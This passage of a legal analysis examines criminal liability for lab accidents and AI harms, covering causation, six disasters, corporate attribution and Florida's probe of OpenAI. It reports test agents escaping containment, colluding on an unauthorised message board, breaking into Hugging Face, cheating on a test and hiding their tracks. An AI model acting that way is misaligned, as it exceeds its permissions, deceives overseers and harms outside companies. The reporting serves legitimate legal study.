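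American defendants can make a version of the argument in *Rose*, because under the Model Penal Code jurors judge negligence by "the circumstances known to" the defendant. Jurors could answer it much as the judges did in *Winterton*, by finding that the known circumstances already called for a check.

### Proving the cause of a death

In both countries, a prosecutor normally has to show that the victim would not have died when they did but for the defendant's conduct. The conduct need not be the only cause, or even the main one. If the hospital in the test-network case had poor backup systems, that would not clear the developer. But when the accusation is a failure to act, English jurors have to be sure that proper care would have prevented the death. The CPS quotes a judge who told the jury to acquit two doctors unless it was sure that good treatment would have saved the patient.

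This requirement could decide the laboratory case. A civil jury might infer that the low containment level probably led to the infection, but a criminal jury should acquit if there is a real possibility that the worker's glove would have torn at the higher level too. The prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the worker inhaled the virus at an open bench and the higher level required an airtight cabinet.

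American law also excludes deaths that are too remote or accidental. Some states that base their codes on the Model Penal Code add a further limit. In *State v. Pelham*, New Jersey's highest court repeated the rule that a jury may find a death too "dependent on another's volitional act" to justify a conviction, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-215* describes a similar provision. Passing influenza to another person would rarely be a volitional act, because most people who do it do not know it. But if a worker knew about the infection and boarded a crowded plane anyway, a jury might blame that worker instead of the laboratory head for the deaths that followed.

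Since 2000, French law has required a more serious fault to convict an individual who caused a death indirectly than one who caused it directly. Ordinary negligence is enough if the person caused the death directly. Someone who only created the conditions for it must have deliberately broken a specific safety rule, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave danger that the person could not have been unaware of. A laboratory head whose choice of containment let a worker become infected would probably be an indirect cause. Companies can be convicted for ordinary negligence whether they caused the death directly or indirectly.

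### When someone else chooses to kill

When a virus escapes through a faulty cabinet, no one has chosen to hurt the victims. But if a researcher publishes a method for making the virus and a terrorist follows it, English law generally treats the terrorist alone as the cause of the harm, because the terrorist acted deliberately. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier was not guilty of manslaughter because the user's act was free, deliberate and informed.

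English judges applied this rule strictly in April 2026. Benjamin Field had supplied whisky to a 69-year-old man, who drank it and died, probably from the combination of the whisky and a sedative. A jury convicted Field of murder, but the Court of Appeal (2026) quashed the conviction, partly because the man knew he was drinking whisky, and Field's alleged secret wish for him to die did not make that choice less free. The judges ordered a retrial but also let the prosecution appeal to the Supreme Court, so the rule may change. If even a supplier who wants a death can escape liability this way, a scientist who publishes a paper for honest reasons is in little danger of a manslaughter conviction in England.

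American courts are more willing to hold someone responsible for deaths caused by another person's crime if that crime was foreseeable. James and Jennifer Crumbley bought their 15-year-old son a gun, which he used to kill four students at his Michigan high school in 2021. An appeals court let prosecutors try the parents for involuntary manslaughter because they had allegedly failed to secure the gun or take him out of school after he made threatening statements (WNMU-FM, 2023). Michigan's Supreme Court let that ruling stand (Fortune, 2023), and juries later convicted both parents. *Killing Through Their Kids* (Taxman, 2025) describes these as the first homicide convictions of a school shooter's parents.

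The same court, the Michigan Court of Appeals, set a limit on manslaughter liability in *People v Aiyash* (2024). A petrol station attendant had locked the door during an argument with a customer over a small purchase, trapping other customers inside. The customer then shot three of them, killing one. According to PastPaperHero's summary, *People v. Aiyash, 2024 WL 4293329 (2024)*, the court held that the attendant could not have foreseen the shooting, which therefore broke the chain of causation.

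The important difference is how much the defendant knew about the particular killer. A virologist who publishes a method knows that somebody might misuse it but has no warning about any one reader, and so is more like the attendant than the Crumbleys. An AI developer may know more, because it can read its users' conversations. If its staff had seen one user planning an attack and left the account open, a prosecutor could argue that they ignored a specific threat, as the Crumbleys did. Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI may test a version of that argument.

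Causation is simpler in the test-network case. The rule about free and informed choices applies only to people, and the law does not treat an AI agent as a person. The developer therefore cannot blame the agent for the hospital deaths, just as a factory owner cannot blame a machine.

### Six disasters and their prosecutions

Prosecutors have rarely tested these rules in virology or AI research, so the best evidence comes from neighbouring fields. The table lists the main charges that followed six disasters. Two were laboratory accidents, and the others involved scientific advice, engineering or automated driving.

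| Disaster | Defendant | Main charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham smallpox death, 1978 | University of Birmingham | Workplace safety offence | Case dismissed |
| UCLA laboratory fire, 2008 | Patrick Harran, chemist | Wilful safety violations | Dismissed under an agreement |
| UCLA laboratory fire, 2008 | University of California | Wilful safety violations | Dropped under an agreement |
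| L'Aquila earthquake, 2009 | Six scientists | Manslaughter | Convicted, then cleared on appeal |
| L'Aquila earthquake, 2009 | One government official | Manslaughter | Convicted, with a suspended sentence |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | BP | Manslaughter | Guilty plea |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Two rig supervisors | Manslaughter | Dismissed or dropped |
| Camp Fire, 2018 | PG&E | Manslaughter | Guilty plea |
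| Uber test-car death, 2018 | Safety driver | Negligent homicide | Guilty plea to endangerment |

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox in 1978, ten months after the world's last known natural case. Her studio was one floor above a laboratory that worked with the virus. Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, considered whether the virus had reached her through the air, another person or contaminated equipment, but came to no definite conclusion. The investigators could not question Parker or Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, who had taken his own life. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the university. Local magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons, and the government minister who introduced Shooter's report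 wrote that the outbreak remained unexplained. Sequencing can now link a death to a laboratory's strain much more reliably, but it may still not show how the strain got out.

Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant in Harran's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, was filling a syringe with a chemical that ignites in air. The plunger came out and the chemical caught fire. She was not wearing a protective coat and died of her burns 18 days later. Two months before the accident, inspectors had found people in the laboratory working without coats. A state investigator recommended a manslaughter charge, but the district attorney instead charged Harran with safety offences, which did not require proof that he had been reckless about her life.

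The university avoided trial in 2012 by accepting responsibility for conditions in the laboratory, improving safety and endowing a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. Under a separate agreement in 2014, Harran did 800 hours of community service and paid $10,000 to a burns centre without pleading guilty, and a judge later dismissed the charges. This prosecution was stronger than most research cases because the cause of Sangji's death was known and a written inspection had identified the missing precaution.

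Prosecutors in L'Aquila, Italy, charged six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, with wrongly reassuring the public before an earthquake, although many people remember the charge as failing to predict it. The seven had met in the city to assess the risk after months of small tremors. De Bernardinis told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, which was scientifically wrong. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that 29 of them had stayed indoors because of the reassurance, although local families traditionally went outside after a tremor.

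In 2012 a judge sentenced all seven men to six years in prison. Two years later an appeals court acquitted the scientists, finding that their assessment was consistent with the science of the time and that De Bernardinis alone was responsible for the reassurance. It cut his sentence to two years, suspended, and held him responsible for only some of the deaths. Italy's highest court upheld the result in 2015. The acquittals suggest that judges are reluctant to punish experts for an opinion that other experts could reasonably share, even if it proves disastrous.

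Eleven men died on the Deepwater Horizon rig when BP's oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. BP pleaded guilty to eleven counts under a federal statute on deaths aboard ships, which requires proof of only ordinary negligence, and agreed to pay $4 billion to settle all the criminal charges. Its plea relied on the conduct of its two rig supervisors, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, who had accepted a poor explanation for abnormal pressure readings.

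Prosecutors also charged Vidrine and Kaluza under the statute, but judges ruled that it covered people who ran the vessel, not people who supervised the drilling. Both men still faced ordinary involuntary manslaughter charges, which required proof of gross negligence. Prosecutors dropped those charges in 2015 after concluding that they could not prove them. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and received probation. A jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence.

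The Camp Fire, the deadliest wildfire in California's history, started in November 2018 when a worn metal hook broke on a nearly century-old transmission tower and dropped a live power line. In 2020 the tower's owner, the electricity company PG&E, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire, and was fined about $3.5 million. The local district attorney did not charge any individual, because decisions about maintaining the line had been spread over many people and many years.

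An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the number of safety staff in each car from two to one. US accident investigators criticised the company's safety culture but found that the immediate cause was that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone.

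An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. This case is the closest of all to frontier AI. Engineers and managers had made decisions that left the software less able to avoid a pedestrian, but only Vasquez, whose lapse was recorded on video, was convicted.

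### Who ends up with a conviction

Prosecutors charged eleven individuals over the deaths in the table, ten of them with homicide. Only De Bernardinis has a homicide conviction that survived appeal. Vidrine and Vasquez pleaded guilty to lesser crimes, and the other eight have no conviction. None of the eleven served a prison sentence for the deaths. Both organisations charged with manslaughter pleaded guilty. The table covers famous cases and leaves out most of the disasters after which nobody was charged, so the true rate of conviction may well be lower.

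Companies are easier to convict partly because a prosecutor does not have to put all the blame on one person. They also have less reason to contest charges, since a company cannot go to prison and a guilty plea ends years of uncertainty. An engineer facing ten years in prison will usually insist on a trial or a very light plea deal. However, the rules for attributing an employee's fault to a company differ between countries, and a company with obvious failings can avoid charges altogether, as Uber did in Arizona.

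The success of a prosecution depended more on identifying a physical cause than on the number of deaths. Investigators could point to PG&E's broken hook and BP's misread pressure test, but in Birmingham they could not say how the virus had travelled one floor. Each individual whose conviction stood had personally done something specific shortly before the deaths, such as giving a false reassurance or looking at a phone, while shared judgements made in meetings were much harder to punish.

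Welansky, Winterton and Xiao, who all received substantial prison sentences, also each personally controlled the activity that led to the deaths. An ordinary person could have understood the danger of a locked fire exit, an unsupported trench or a diabetic going without insulin, but jurors in a virology or AI trial would have to rely on experts who disagree about the danger.

Regulatory charges avoid many of these problems because prosecutors do not have to prove that a breach killed anyone. 6 Pump Court, a group of barristers, reports that the Pirbright Institute pleaded guilty to eight breaches of its licence to handle animal pathogens, including failures to assess risks and maintain air pressure. Each breach carried a maximum fine of £5,000. Individuals can be hard to convict even of regulatory offences. Times Higher Education's *Watchdog on safety keeps bite* (1995) reports that Clive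 Bird, a chemist at King's College London, was charged with failing to make a suitable risk assessment before an explosion in which a student lost part of a thumb and forefinger. In 1995 a judge ordered the jury to acquit him before hearing his defence.

### Charging the two fatal cases

In the laboratory case, the most likely defendant is the scientist who signed the risk assessment and then chose the lower biosafety level. An American prosecutor could charge manslaughter, using the assessment to prove that the scientist knew of the risk, and add negligent homicide in case jurors believed the scientist had honestly stopped worrying about it. In England, the assessment would also rebut any defence based on *Rose*, because the team had already looked for dangers and found one.

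Defence experts could still testify that many competent virologists work at the lower level, and that the chance of a fatal outbreak was remote when the experiment began. The prosecutor's best reply would be that this strain was more transmissible than the ones those virologists handle. But unless investigators could reconstruct how the worker became infected, the case might fail on causation, as the Birmingham case may have. Even with 40 people dead, the scientist would then have good reason to hold out for an agreement like Harran's.

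In the test-network case, prosecutors could largely prove causation from the AI developer's logs, but they would still have to find a guilty individual. One engineer may have misconfigured the connection, another may have lowered the agent's safeguards and a manager may have approved the test, without any of them knowing what the others knew. Under the *Kuddus* ruling, an English prosecutor could not attribute colleagues' knowledge to any one of them.

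*Rose* would also help the defence, since only a further check would have revealed the open connection. The prosecutor would do better to accuse the manager of starting the test with the safeguards lowered and the network unchecked, because the manager knew both facts. Even then, jurors in England would have to be sure that there was an obvious risk of death, not just of stolen data or damaged computers. An American charge of negligent homicide would have a somewhat better chance.

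If the developer had assigned someone to watch the agent and stop it, and that person was looking at a phone when the agent reached the hospital, Uber's case suggests that a prosecutor would probably find that person much easier to charge than anyone who designed the test.

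## When a company or its officers answer for what an AI system did

PG&E pleaded guilty to manslaughter after its staff neglected a transmission tower, and BP did so after its staff misread a pressure test. To convict a company, a prosecutor normally has to attribute to it what particular people did and thought, and countries differ over which people count. Legislators and judges wrote these rules with human staff in mind, so the rules fit badly when an AI agent does something nobody at the company wanted.

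### Whose fault counts as the company's

US federal courts apply the broadest rule, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). A company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted the rule in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which railway staff paid illegal rebates to sugar companies. The employee can be junior and can even be disobeying orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent joined an illegal boycott of suppliers after his managers had told him not to, and an appeals court upheld the company's conviction.

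Prosecutors can sometimes prove what a company knew by adding together what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report withdrawals of that size but did not. Some staff may have known about the withdrawals and others about the reporting rule, but the appeals court held that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Other judges have doubted this reasoning. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury combine what innocent employees separately knew to find that a company knew its claims for payment were false.

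Manslaughter and reckless endangerment are mostly state crimes, and many states are stricter about whose fault can make a company guilty. Under the Model Penal Code, a company is guilty of most serious crimes only if its board or a "high managerial agent" committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the crime.

English law used to be narrower still. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket sold washing powder at full price after running out of packs at the advertised price. The House of Lords held that the shop's manager, who should have noticed, was too junior to count as the company, so Tesco escaped conviction. Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes in 2023 and has since widened the change. According to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), an English company is now guilty if a senior manager commits an offence while using the authority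 of their job. The 2023 statute defines a senior manager as someone who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation. The head of model testing at an AI company would probably qualify, but an engineer on the team would not.

Parliament had already dealt with deaths separately, in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Before the Act, prosecutors had to show that a sufficiently senior person was guilty. They could not do so after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people, and the manslaughter case against its owner collapsed. Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected, and senior management's part was a substantial element of the failure. Jurors can consider whether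 attitudes within the organisation encouraged people to ignore safety rules. The organisation faces an unlimited fine, but prosecutors cannot use the Act against individuals. The first company convicted under it, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, was fined £385,000 in 2011. It had let a young geologist collect soil samples alone in an unsupported pit, which collapsed and killed him.

Canada changed its law after an explosion killed 26 miners at the Westray coal mine in 1992. For crimes of negligence, its courts can now combine the conduct of several employees, even if none of them did enough to be guilty alone. The organisation is guilty if the senior officer responsible for that part of its work also fell markedly short of the care needed to prevent the offence. Australia's federal criminal code lets prosecutors prove a company's fault by showing that its culture tolerated or encouraged breaking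 the law. Both approaches suit research because a large team can make a dangerous decision without any one member knowing all the facts.

### Officers who took no part in the offence

To convict a company's chief executive, a prosecutor ordinarily has to prove that the executive personally committed the crime or helped with it, even if the company itself has been convicted. American courts make an exception for certain regulatory offences under the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

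Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that repackaged drugs and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled, and the drug in one was weaker than it should have been. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, who had no personal connection with the shipments. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four because he shared responsibility for the business that had broken the law.

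The Court explained the doctrine more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him about them. He passed the matter to subordinates he trusted, but a second inspection still found rodents. Park was convicted and fined $250. The Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An officer can argue in defence that he was powerless to prevent a violation.

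In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences under the responsible corporate officer doctrine for two egg-company executives, after a salmonella outbreak that may have made tens of thousands of people ill. But Slabe points out that the Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to public welfare offences, such as those involving food and drug safety, and to regulatory crimes with modest penalties. An employee's recklessness does not make an executive guilty of manslaughter under the doctrine.

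A prosecutor who wanted to treat the head of an AI company like Park would therefore need a regulatory offence to charge, and no federal statute appears to make it a crime to test an AI agent unsafely. Food companies, by contrast, have faced detailed safety rules backed by criminal penalties for generations. England has a broader equivalent in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. If a company commits an offence under the Act because of a director's neglect, the director is guilty too and can go to prison.

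### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI internally tested its agents' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. Slabe recounts that the agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other company. They were trying to cheat on the test and cover their tracks. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

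The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* states that teams at OpenAI noticed agents misbehaving in late May and did not raise the alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had not stopped the test and paused training when it discovered the message board, and noted that the outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and no access to the internal model largely responsible for starting the attack. The public record shows that people inside OpenAI had warnings before the breach, but not exactly which people had them or whether they could have stopped the test.

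If a person had done what the agents did, the obvious charge would have been hacking. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. In England, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 likewise requires that the defendant meant to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents inside Hugging Face's systems. The agents did try to gain access, but a court cannot convict software, and *respondeat superior* does not let a prosecutor attribute an agent's aims to its developer, because the agent is not an employee.

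Other offences fit no better. Nobody died, so manslaughter did not apply, and an intrusion into a company that hosts AI models does not obviously endanger anyone's life. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI statutes arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Hugging Face could have sued for its losses, but it chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe thinks this was a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

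Slabe concludes that the conduct was "criminal in substance" but that the law did not cover it. He is right about this incident, but the gap in the law is narrower than he suggests. An engineer who deliberately sends an agent to break into a hospital's computers is guilty of hacking, just as if he had typed the commands himself. For crimes of recklessness, a prosecutor can treat the decision to start or continue the test as the criminal conduct and the agent as the means of harm.

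Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes *People v. Knoller*, a California case that shows how this works when an animal does the killing. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large, aggressive dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. In about 30 incidents, the dogs had threatened or attacked people and other dogs, or been out of control. Knoller admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them, but she kept walking them without muzzles, and they killed a neighbour. The California Supreme Court ruled that she could be guilty of murder if she had been aware that her conduct endangered someone's life. Her guilt did not depend on what the dogs intended. If OpenAI's agents had killed someone, a prosecutor could have used the warnings from late May to show similar awareness, provided that the warnings pointed to a danger to life.

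The main gap in existing law, then, is unintended conduct by an AI agent that would be an intentional crime if a person did it but that puts nobody in physical danger. Data theft is the most likely example. Slabe reports that Anthropic, after reviewing its own tests, disclosed three earlier intrusions from environments left unsealed "due to a misunderstanding". Meta made a similar disclosure in August. Prosecutors could not easily have charged those companies with hacking either.

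### Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system like an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks it is obsolete to assume that a company can act only through human beings, according to Slabe's summary of his proposal. To close the gap, he would have courts treat an AI system's conduct as a company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Prosecutors could then use all existing corporate criminal law against OpenAI for the Hugging Face intrusion, without waiting for legislators to write a new offence for each kind of harm.

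Slabe calls this an elegant repair but prefers a new failure-to-prevent offence, for three reasons. One is that *respondeat superior* takes no account of precautions, so a developer that had done everything possible to contain its agents would be as guilty as one that had done nothing. American companies already face this rule for human employees, but prosecutors often soften it by declining to charge a company with a good compliance programme. This leniency is less reassuring for AI developers, because they cannot predict an agent's behaviour as well as most employers can predict their staff's.

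Slabe's next objection is that an AI system can act but has no mind to be guilty. Diamantis would let courts infer a company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Hundreds of agents attacking the same company might well amount to such a pattern, but a single break-in at one hospital by one agent might not. Slabe adds that a pattern could be difficult to prove, and that METR has described how complex and expensive such an investigation would be. Prosecutors would also rely largely on the developer's own logs.

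He also objects that prosecutors would still have to match an agent's behaviour to the elements of crimes written for people. This might not be too hard for hacking, since an agent that searches for a stolen password and uses it is plainly trying to get in. It would be much harder for manslaughter in a state that requires awareness of the risk. A court would have to decide whether software that shut down a hospital's computers was aware that patients might die.

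Developers would also dispute the conditions of control and benefit. They would say that they did not control an agent that had escaped, and that they gained nothing when an agent cheated on a test they relied on for accurate results. A court could answer that a developer had control if it had the power to stop the agent, and that it benefits from the testing programme as a whole. That answer seems right, because otherwise a developer would be safest from prosecution when it had lost control completely.

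### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that prosecutors were investigating whether OpenAI was criminally responsible. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder." In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), his office relies on a Florida law under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it.

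The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its civil *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI that Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, asked ChatGPT how many victims it would take to attract media coverage. According to the complaint, ChatGPT said that a shooting with fewer victims could still attract national coverage in certain circumstances. It also told him when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the attack, how to operate a gun. Prosecutors later extended the investigation to the killing of two University of South Florida students, whose alleged killer had also asked ChatGPT questions.

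OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026), the company said ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find on the internet and had not promoted illegal activity. It also said it had voluntarily shared information with the police.

Uthmeier's remark about murder relies on something close to Diamantis's proposal, because he treats the chatbot as the wrongdoer and the company as answerable for it. Under existing law, prosecutors need a person at OpenAI who had the necessary state of mind. This may be why their subpoena demanded the company's policies on users who threaten to harm others, its rules for reporting crimes to the police, and charts showing who its executives and senior managers were on three dates, including the day of the shooting.

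The necessary state of mind is also very hard to prove. To convict an accomplice, a Florida jury must find that the person consciously intended the crime to happen. A librarian who answered all of Ikner's questions would not be guilty of murder without that intention, however careless the answers were. The complaint's account of the shooting names no employee who read the conversations beforehand, let alone one who wanted Ikner to succeed.

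Just Security compares two earlier prosecutions of companies whose customers were committing crimes. Managers of Backpage, a website known for prostitution advertisements, had their staff edit the advertisements to disguise what was being sold and coach customers on getting past the site's own checks. Two officers pleaded guilty, and juries convicted three others. FedEx kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings from officials, but it gave them the same service as everyone else. The government dropped that case four days into the trial. The Supreme Court similarly held in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorists who used social media, that a company does not aid a crime merely by providing a general service that criminals misuse.

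OpenAI looks more like FedEx than Backpage, because it offers the same chatbot to everybody. A prosecutor could reply that ChatGPT wrote its answers to suit Ikner's questions, whereas FedEx only carried parcels. Detailed help counted against Backpage because it showed what the people who gave it wanted. No OpenAI employee wrote ChatGPT's answers, so their detail shows much less about what anyone at the company wanted.

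Eugene Volokh, a law professor emeritus at UCLA, told Central Florida Public Media that Uthmeier would have a difficult time if he brings charges. He also worried that criminal liability would push AI companies to monitor their users and guess which might be criminals. Mary Anne Franks, a professor at George Washington University's law school, thought the investigation was important whatever its outcome because it draws attention to the dangers of these systems. An AI strategist interviewed for the same article compared OpenAI to a carmaker whose customer uses a car to kill. The comparison would fail if OpenAI's staff had seen a user's plans, because a carmaker never sees its customers' plans.

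On 1 June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office said the criminal investigation was continuing. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged OpenAI or any of its staff since then.

### Helping a user and developing AI recklessly

Florida's aiding and abetting theory is different from the claim that OpenAI develops AI recklessly, although Uthmeier makes both accusations. An accomplice's guilt depends on someone else's crime, while a reckless developer is guilty because of its own decision to build, test or release something dangerous, even if no one else committed a crime.

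| | Helping a user commit a crime | Reckless development |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Assisting a particular crime | Building, testing or releasing the system |
| State of mind | Wanting the crime to succeed | Awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk |
| Most useful evidence | What staff knew about that user | Test results, warnings and the decision to go ahead |
| Earlier prosecution | Backpage | Ford |

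Just Security's main example of a prosecution for reckless development is *State v. Ford Motor Co.* Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died when the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto caught fire. They argued that executives knew about the design flaw and ignored it to save money. The jury acquitted the company. The case established that a state can prosecute a manufacturer for a dangerous design, but convictions on that basis are still hard to win.

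A prosecutor in Florida could charge manslaughter by culpable negligence, which is close to recklessness and would not require proof that anyone wanted the shooting. The charge would concern how OpenAI trained and released ChatGPT, not whether the company sided with one user. But the defence would argue that the gunman's own choice broke the chain of causation. That argument would not be available in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, where the developer was running the agents itself.

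### The civil suit and the request to halt development

Uthmeier's office sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a Florida state court on 1 June. The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, gross negligence, defective design, public nuisance and four violations of the state's consumer protection statute. The state does not have to prove that anyone intended a crime. Under the consumer statute, a company that "should have known" its conduct was unfair can owe up to $10,000 for each violation.

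The gross negligence count comes closest to alleging reckless development. It alleges that OpenAI ignored precautions its own scientists had urged and that Altman personally pushed out GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT, without enough safety review. An executive is personally liable for torts he takes part in, so Uthmeier does not need the doctrine in *Park* to sue Altman. Uthmeier must still prove that Altman made the decisions in question, and the complaint alleges that Altman chose which features went into production.

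OpenAI moved the suit to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law because it relied on a federal children's privacy statute. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that Florida asked on 10 July for the case to return to state court, since all its claims were under state law. Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) reports that the federal judge agreed in September.

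On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI while the suit continues. According to Rohrer (2026), in *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development*, the order would require OpenAI to stop developing AI models without independent safety mechanisms, keep minors off ChatGPT, stop giving it human attributes, prevent it from soliciting engagement, and stop advertising it as safe, accurate or reliable.

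Most of the evidence for halting development concerns agents that escaped or misbehaved, including those that attacked Hugging Face. Uthmeier also quoted Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, who said there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" and that OpenAI was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the motion's argument that OpenAI's leaders themselves called for a slowdown and "asked the government to tie them to the mast."

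OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). Walker and Lotz add that OpenAI had recently paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI could argue that this pause makes the order unnecessary, while Florida could argue that it shows the company is able to comply.

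The request to halt development is the hardest part of the motion to justify legally. A Florida judge deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether irreparable harm would otherwise follow, whether money could compensate for it, and what the public interest requires. The suit is mainly about how OpenAI designed and marketed a chatbot that Floridians already use. Keeping children off ChatGPT would directly address that complaint, but stopping work in California on unreleased models would not. A judge might also hesitate to decide which outside safety mechanisms are good enough. Uthmeier's best argument is probably public nuisance, since a court can act against a nuisance before it does further harm, and an escaped AI agent can reach computers in Florida.

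The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. Other states have begun to use their own consumer protection laws against OpenAI. Slabe notes that Alabama served a subpoena on the company on 24 August, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls.

### Who knew what in the two invented cases

In the laboratory case, the scientist who signed the risk assessment knew which biosafety level it recommended and chose a lower one. Under *respondeat superior*, the employer would be guilty of any crime the scientist committed by doing so, because running the experiment was part of the job. In a state that follows the Model Penal Code, the prosecutor would have to connect senior managers to the crime. Suppose the institution's biosafety committee, which reviews experiments before they begin, had read the assessment and approved the lower level anyway. If senior managers knew and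 let the decision stand, a jury could find that they had recklessly tolerated the danger. If the team had kept the assessment to itself, senior managers might not have known about the danger.

An English prosecutor would face a similar difficulty at a large university, where one laboratory is not a substantial part of the organisation and its head is probably not a senior manager. The same scientist might well be a senior manager at a small biotechnology company. Under the 2007 Act, the university could still be guilty of corporate manslaughter if its senior managers had no system for noticing that a team had ignored its own safety advice, even if none of them knew of the experiment.

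In the test-network case, the manager knew that the safeguards were low and the network unchecked, but the engineer who misconfigured the connection may not have noticed the mistake. In that case, adding up everyone's knowledge as in *Bank of New England* would not help a prosecutor, because no employee knew that the network was open. But if the engineer had seen the open connection and recorded it in a file that the manager never read, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew an agent with lowered safeguards had a way out. Even then, consciously disregarding a risk of death requires more than knowing separate facts, and many judges would want proof that at least one person had put the facts together.

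Canadian law would suit this case better because a court could combine the engineer's mistake with the manager's failure to check. It would then examine whether the senior officer in charge of testing had fallen markedly below a reasonable standard of care. In England, the 2007 Act would let jurors judge the developer's whole procedure for approving tests if the patients died in the United Kingdom. A conviction would be much more likely if the developer had received warnings like those OpenAI's staff saw in late May and had changed nothing.

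The chief executives in both cases would probably not be convicted unless they had taken part in the decision or known of the danger. An American prosecutor could use *Park* only with a suitable regulatory offence, which would be easier to find in the laboratory case because rules on workplace safety and dangerous pathogens already exist.

Nobody dies in the harmless variants, so corporate manslaughter is unavailable. In England, the best charge may be under the Health and Safety at Work Act, which requires employers to protect the public as well as their staff from risks created by their work. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction because its cooling system contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The prosecution did not have to prove that any bacteria had reached a passer-by, because the possibility of danger was enough. The virologists' employer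 could be guilty on the same basis. No court appears to have applied the Act to an escaped AI agent, but its wording covers any risk to health or safety from the way an employer runs its business. A developer would have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable to keep the agent contained.

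## Proposals for a new class of liability

Between July and September 2026, a campaign group, a lawyer, a state attorney general and two members of Congress each proposed a new way to hold AI developers liable for serious harm. They disagree about what should trigger liability, what fault a court must find, who should be liable, what defence should be available and what the sanction should be. For pathogen research, American lawmakers have relied mostly on withdrawing public money, and on a few outright bans.

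### Strict liability for catastrophes

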